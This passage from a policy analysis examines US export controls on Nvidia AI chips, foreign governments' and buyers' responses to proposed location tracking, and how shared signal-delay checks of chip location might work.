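BIS followed in January 2026 with a rule allowing case-by-case approval for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory slower than 6.5 terabytes per second. This made the H200 eligible. It scores about 15,800, nearly seven times as much as the H20, whose sales the government had stopped less than a year earlier. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are above the limits. Exporters also had to meet conditions on American supply, independent testing and checks on their customers.

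The supercomputer limits had also risen, but officials in the 1990s argued that the machines had become too common to control. The H200, by contrast, was still expensive and hard to make in 2026, and the administration chose to permit some sales even though it could have kept refusing them.

### What made controls last

CoCom lasted 45 years and had a clear target, the Soviet bloc. McLoughlin and Fergusson say that disagreement over which countries to control helped end it in 1994. Its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lets each member decide for itself what to export, even if another member has refused the same sale. The January 2025 rule had a similar problem because it restricted friendly countries such as Poland and Iceland in order to keep chips from China. Those countries had little reason to defend the rule, though a change of president probably did more to end it.

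Cooperation between allies matters most when several countries make the product. The United States and Japan could control supercomputers because they made most of them. Even so, they disagreed in 1993, when the United States raised their shared limit to 2,000 MTOPS and Japan would accept only 1,500. Nvidia's strong position gives the United States more freedom to control AI chips than the machines that make them, many of which come from Dutch and Japanese companies.

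More money is also at stake now. In 2004 American companies exported $780 million worth of computers and components to China, about 3 percent of their total exports of these goods. Most of that trade probably needed no licence. Nvidia alone sold more than 20 times that amount in China in its 2025 financial year, so it had much more reason to seek changes to the rules. Buyers' complaints had less effect on the navigation limit because the limit cost manufacturers almost nothing.

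A statute makes a control harder to withdraw, as the failed repeal of 2003 shows. It can also keep a threshold in force after the threshold has stopped making sense. In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, Flynn (2026) told senators that Congress should not lock in the technical details of export controls for years at a time. The supercomputer law supports his point, since its original threshold led to inspections of machines that were becoming ordinary. A law that requires evidence of diversion without specifying a computing speed should stay useful for longer.

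### Whether controls mainly hurt American companies

Flynn, who speaks for 80 technology companies, also objects more broadly that when the United States acts alone, American companies lose customers to foreign competitors and so have less money for research. He points out that about three-quarters of the American chip industry's sales in 2023 were abroad. China, meanwhile, has produced its own AI chips with chipmaking machines that it bought legally from American allies.

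In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors to several Chinese supercomputing centres. The next year China announced the Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese processors and was then the fastest computer in the world. Work on those processors had started before the ban. The ban cost Intel sales but did not keep China from the top of the rankings.

There is less evidence that earlier controls shifted sales to foreign competitors. In 1998 American manufacturers told GAO that they had lost no supercomputer sales in countries of concern to foreign rivals, according to GAO's *Export Controls*. Few such rivals existed. That finding does not cover sales prevented by licence refusals or whether controls encouraged buyers to develop their own machines later.

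A single record-breaking computer is also a poor test of whether controls can limit AI, because a government can gather enough good processors for one machine long before its factories can supply hundreds of data centres. The Soviet bloc's computers had fallen far behind by the end of the Cold War, which suggests that controls can slow an adversary when allies enforce them for decades. But the Soviet economy had many other weaknesses, and modern China has a much larger electronics industry and many more customers for its chips.

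## How foreign governments and buyers respond

Opponents of a tracking mandate predict that foreign buyers would choose Chinese chips over American ones that report their location. As of early December 2026, no buyer outside China appears to have publicly done so. China's government has discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips partly on security grounds, but it was already trying to replace them. Buyers in the Gulf and South-East Asia have accepted other American conditions, or are trying to meet them. But Nvidia made location software compulsory for some foreign customers only on 30 November, so it is too early to know how they will respond.

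### China's warnings about the H20

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip on 31 July 2025, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claims by American experts, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The regulator named no experts and gave no technical evidence that the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025).

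A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the largest likely fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been a much greater threat. China began one of the American memory-chip maker Micron in March 2023, and Micron failed it seven weeks later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains, and private companies also became wary of them. China does not appear to have opened a similar review of Nvidia.

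Chinese officials have put informal pressure on buyers. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that authorities sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government and national security work.

### Whether tracking proposals caused the distrust

In its quarterly report of August 2026, Nvidia (2026) told investors that draft American bills had already hurt its business by leading the Chinese government to question the H20, which discouraged customers. The timing partly supports this. Sponsors introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the White House recommended exploring location features about a week before the Chinese government summoned Nvidia.

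But Beijing had started turning companies away from the H20 before the summons, and it had another grievance. On 15 July the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Washington wanted China to keep using America's fourth-best AI chip. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* cites a Financial Times report that Chinese officials found his remarks "insulting" and that three agencies stepped up their efforts to promote Chinese chips. Notebookcheck reports that within a week of the remarks, the internet regulator had told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering H20s, citing security. According to Fudzilla, a person close to the regulators said Lutnick had given them "one more reason" to favour Chinese chips.

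Chinese officials may also have been sincerely worried about security. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese ones. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked a decade earlier had shown American spies intercepting exported network equipment to tamper with it.

Even so, Chinese agencies have raised objections to Nvidia that are unrelated to tracking. In September 2025 the antitrust regulator made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them weaker chips, as American rules required. Another agency has endorsed data-centre efficiency standards that Nvidia says could exclude some of its products. Dropping the Chip Security Act would remove one of Beijing's arguments against buying from Nvidia but leave the others.

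### What happened with the H200

By late July 2026, Nvidia had shipped only a fraction of the H200 chips that American licences had allowed since February, because Beijing restricted purchases. Those sales were under $890 million, less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter. After visiting Beijing in May, President Trump said Xi Jinping had not agreed to the purchases because he wanted to build up Chinese chipmakers, according to the Taiwanese report *輝達重返大陸AI晶片市場 賣出頭一批H200占資料中心營收不到1%* (聯合新聞網).

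In the next quarter, sales to China of the H200 and other licensed Hopper chips reached $2.4 billion. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia then stopped the shipments in November without giving a reason.

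Chip sales to China more than doubled after July, when Senate leaders put the Chip Security Act into the defence bill. If fear of tracking had determined Chinese demand, sales should have fallen. Some companies may have bought early to avoid a future tracking requirement, but the simpler explanation is that they bought as many chips as Beijing allowed.

Chinese developers also seem less worried than their government about American control. Leading Chinese AI laboratories have used Nvidia's Blackwell chips in foreign data centres, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops H200 chip sales in China*, even though the owners could monitor or disconnect them. The Chinese case shows that a government can use an American tracking proposal to justify a policy it already wants, but not that a buyer free to choose would refuse a tracked chip.

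### The conditions Gulf states accepted

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have made concessions beyond disclosing where their chips are. In late 2023 the Emirati AI company G42 said it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it had to choose between American and Chinese partners. In May 2025, when the United States and the UAE announced plans for a vast AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to America's and to protect American technology from diversion.

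In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy chips equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, a top Blackwell model. Both had to meet strict security and reporting requirements overseen by BIS. The department did not publish the detailed terms, so it is unclear whether they include location checks.

These buyers accepted American supervision because they got a large supply of chips they could not get elsewhere. For a company that already reports to BIS and has dropped its Chinese suppliers, a location check would be a small addition. But Gulf states negotiated their terms directly with the White House and have a great deal of money to invest, whereas a small data centre company elsewhere has much less to bargain with and might face a new requirement with nothing in return.

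### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia has put part of the American policy into its own rules. In March 2025 its trade minister said Washington wanted his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Since July 2025 anyone who exports high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or moves them through the country, has needed a Malaysian permit and must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The rule does not require any change to the chips themselves, and smugglers can avoid it by not applying, but it shows that Malaysia accepts a duty to stop diversion when its own officials enforce it.

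In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install servers with 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, but her office withdrew the remarks the next day. The week before, the US Commerce Department had warned companies about the legal risks of using Ascend chips. American pressure can make it harder for buyers to switch to Chinese chips, so those who don't switch are not necessarily happy with American terms.

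Malaysia has a lot to lose from a break with American suppliers. IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* reports 385.7 billion ringgit of data-centre investment there since 2021. After Washington announced its new licence rule in November 2026, shares in two Malaysian companies that depend on data-centre construction fell by nearly 20 percent in a day. Investors were reacting to the risk of not getting chips, not to Nvidia's tracking requirement, which the company announced two weeks later.

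On 24 November Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that Singapore was willing to facilitate American checks on how companies used the chips, but that it was not Singapore's job to enforce other countries' export controls. AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) reports that he still expected businesses in Singapore to comply with those controls. A week later Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation and invited it to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres".

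Singtel, Singapore's main telecoms company, rents out computing power on Nvidia chips. It said it would seek the necessary American licences and expected little effect on its business, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*. Most customers for the service are public bodies and researchers in Singapore, so questions about Chinese clients pose little risk to it. In the same article, Ramkishen Rajan, a professor in Singapore, pointed out that two companies in one building could face different rules because one has an American parent. Nvidia's tracking requirement makes a similar distinction, applying only to cloud companies outside the United States.

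### India and the European Union

In January 2025 the Biden administration's global chip rule ranked India below America's closest partners, and India objected more to the limits on supply than to monitoring. In a joint trade statement in February 2026, India and the United States said they would greatly increase trade in AI processors and other data-centre goods. The Indian government subsidises the use of American processors by local companies and researchers while also funding Indian designs. India took a similar approach in the late 1980s, after Washington refused to sell it a more powerful supercomputer. It accepted American safeguards on a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting and began building its own supercomputers.

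India is also willing to do its own inspections of foreign technology. Since April 2025 it has required makers of internet-connected security cameras to submit hardware, software and source code for testing, mainly because it feared Chinese spying. It could ask for the same access to American tracking software. Nvidia publishes the code for the program that customers install but not for the service that receives the data, so the published code would meet only part of such a demand.

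The European Union has agreed in principle to stricter security for chips. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with America's to prevent leakage. In return, the United States would try to make exports easier. Earlier that year, two members of the European Commission had complained that the Biden rule restricted some EU countries and not others, an objection to unequal access like those raised in Singapore and India.

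Many Europeans worry about depending on American technology, mostly because they fear losing access to it. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product. This is good evidence that fear of American control can lead a customer to leave an American company. However, a European company that needs tens of thousands of advanced AI chips has no such ready substitute.

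A shut-off would directly create the danger that worried the court, but a location check would not, because it does not cut anyone off. European buyers would have a recent example to cite against a shut-off.

### Reactions to Nvidia's requirement

Few customers have publicly reacted to the 30 November requirement, apart from the reseller with a base in Malaysia that was willing to install the software. The French trade publication Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) presented the requirement as a way to stop companies evading export controls. In Italy, TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that it raises practical questions for European cloud providers, and that Nvidia has not said when it takes effect or exactly how audits will verify locations.

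No European cloud company appears to have publicly refused, but a few days of silence is weak evidence of consent. These companies need Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia has invested in some of them, including Nebius in Amsterdam and Nscale in London, so managers with doubts have good reason to raise them privately.

Foreign governments have also said little about the Chip Security Act. Apart from the Chinese regulator's reference to American lawmakers in 2025, there seems to be no official foreign statement on its location requirement. In April 2026 China's commerce ministry threatened "resolute and necessary measures" over a group of American export bills, but Xinhua's *China warns against U.S. export control bills, vows to defend firms' interests* (2026) names only the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*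 reports that China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction" in November in response to the new licence and cloud rules.

### How to tell whether tracking has cost sales

| Evidence | What would count | Observed by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | A buyer cancels an order, or asks for untracked chips, and gives tracking as the reason | No public case |
| Switching | Buyers subject to tracking move to Chinese chips more than similar buyers who are not, at comparable prices and delivery times | No; the requirement is too new |
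| Procurement rules | A government bars tracked hardware from some or all purchases | Partly, in China; no known case elsewhere |

The Chinese case is only partial evidence that a government would exclude chips for reporting their location, because officials discouraged purchases through private notices and did not show that the H20 could be tracked. A published rule excluding chips for that reason would be much stronger evidence. The closest European rule is SecNumCloud, a French security certificate for cloud services that requires protection from non-European laws. It restricts who can control the cloud company, but a certified provider can still use Nvidia chips.

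Nvidia's total revenue is a poor guide to lost customers. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November licence and cloud rules could cut the company's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. It also reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive said the rules would not affect total revenue because so many customers were waiting. If she is right, another buyer would take any chips that a Malaysian company refused, and the refusal would not show up in Nvidia's results until supply caught up with demand.

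The company's figures by country don't help much either, because it assigns each sale to the place where the direct customer is headquartered. In the quarter to July 2026, customers based in the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for all but $1.3 billion of its $96.2 billion in revenue. Many of these customers build servers for someone else. Researchers would need records of which chips data centres install.

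Such records would allow a comparison between customers, because Nvidia's requirement covers only some of them. Suppose Nvidia's share of new AI chips at specialist cloud companies in Thailand fell from 95 to 85 percent over two years, while its share at Thai telecoms companies outside the requirement fell from 95 to 90 percent. Because both groups would face the same American licence rule and the same offers from Huawei, the 5-point difference would be a rough estimate of the market share Nvidia lost because of tracking. American companies in Thailand would be a poor comparison, because they are exempt from the licence rule as well as from Nvidia's requirement.

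Such a study would also have to account for the supply of Chinese chips. Huawei can't easily meet demand at home, so buyers abroad may be staying with Nvidia for now only because they can't get enough Ascend chips. If Huawei begins exporting in large numbers, a requirement that doesn't drive buyers away today could give them a reason to switch.

### Who could run the checks

More than one party can run signal-delay checks, because any nearby server with a reliable clock can time the chip's signed reply. Singapore's government could run one server and American officials could rent another across town. A chip that answered the first within two milliseconds should answer the second almost as quickly, so a false report from either side would stand out. Singapore could keep the detailed records and tell the American officials only which chips had failed.

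A shared system would fit what Singapore's leaders have said better than a check run entirely by Washington. It could also help Singapore's investigators, because the United States would have to give information as well as receive it. Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 and realised only around June that BIS was interested in it too. A minister, Josephine Teo, said that Super Micro had since given Singapore very little help, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*.

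Europe has some experience with such an arrangement. From 1958, Euratom, the European nuclear agency, ran its own inspections of US-supplied nuclear material, while Washington kept a right to confirm that the system worked. The United States accepted this from allies whose nuclear industries it wanted as customers, and it is in a similar position with AI chips today.

But a host government might be reluctant to expose a profitable data centre. Malaysia has more at stake in its data-centre industry than in the enforcement of American law. Washington would therefore want its own server or a right to spot checks, and it could still refuse licences to a country that ignored failures.

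Honest companies would be most comfortable with checks that only the buyer runs, but those checks would be the least useful against smugglers, since the buyer is often part of the scheme. A workable compromise would let the buyer inspect the software and see every message it sends, and the software would report only whether a chip is in an approved area. Someone other than the buyer would have to run the clock used to check the chip's location.

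Sharing the work of checking chips could ease worries about surveillance, but buyers would still depend on the United States, which would still decide who gets the next shipment. It probably wouldn't change China's policy either, because Beijing wants Chinese chips regardless of who checks the American ones. Countries that want American chips but object to being treated as suspects have the most to gain. Helberg's invitation gives Singapore a chance to propose a trial, in which Washington could promise faster licences to data centres that joined. No government appears to have publicly offered buyers such a deal yet.
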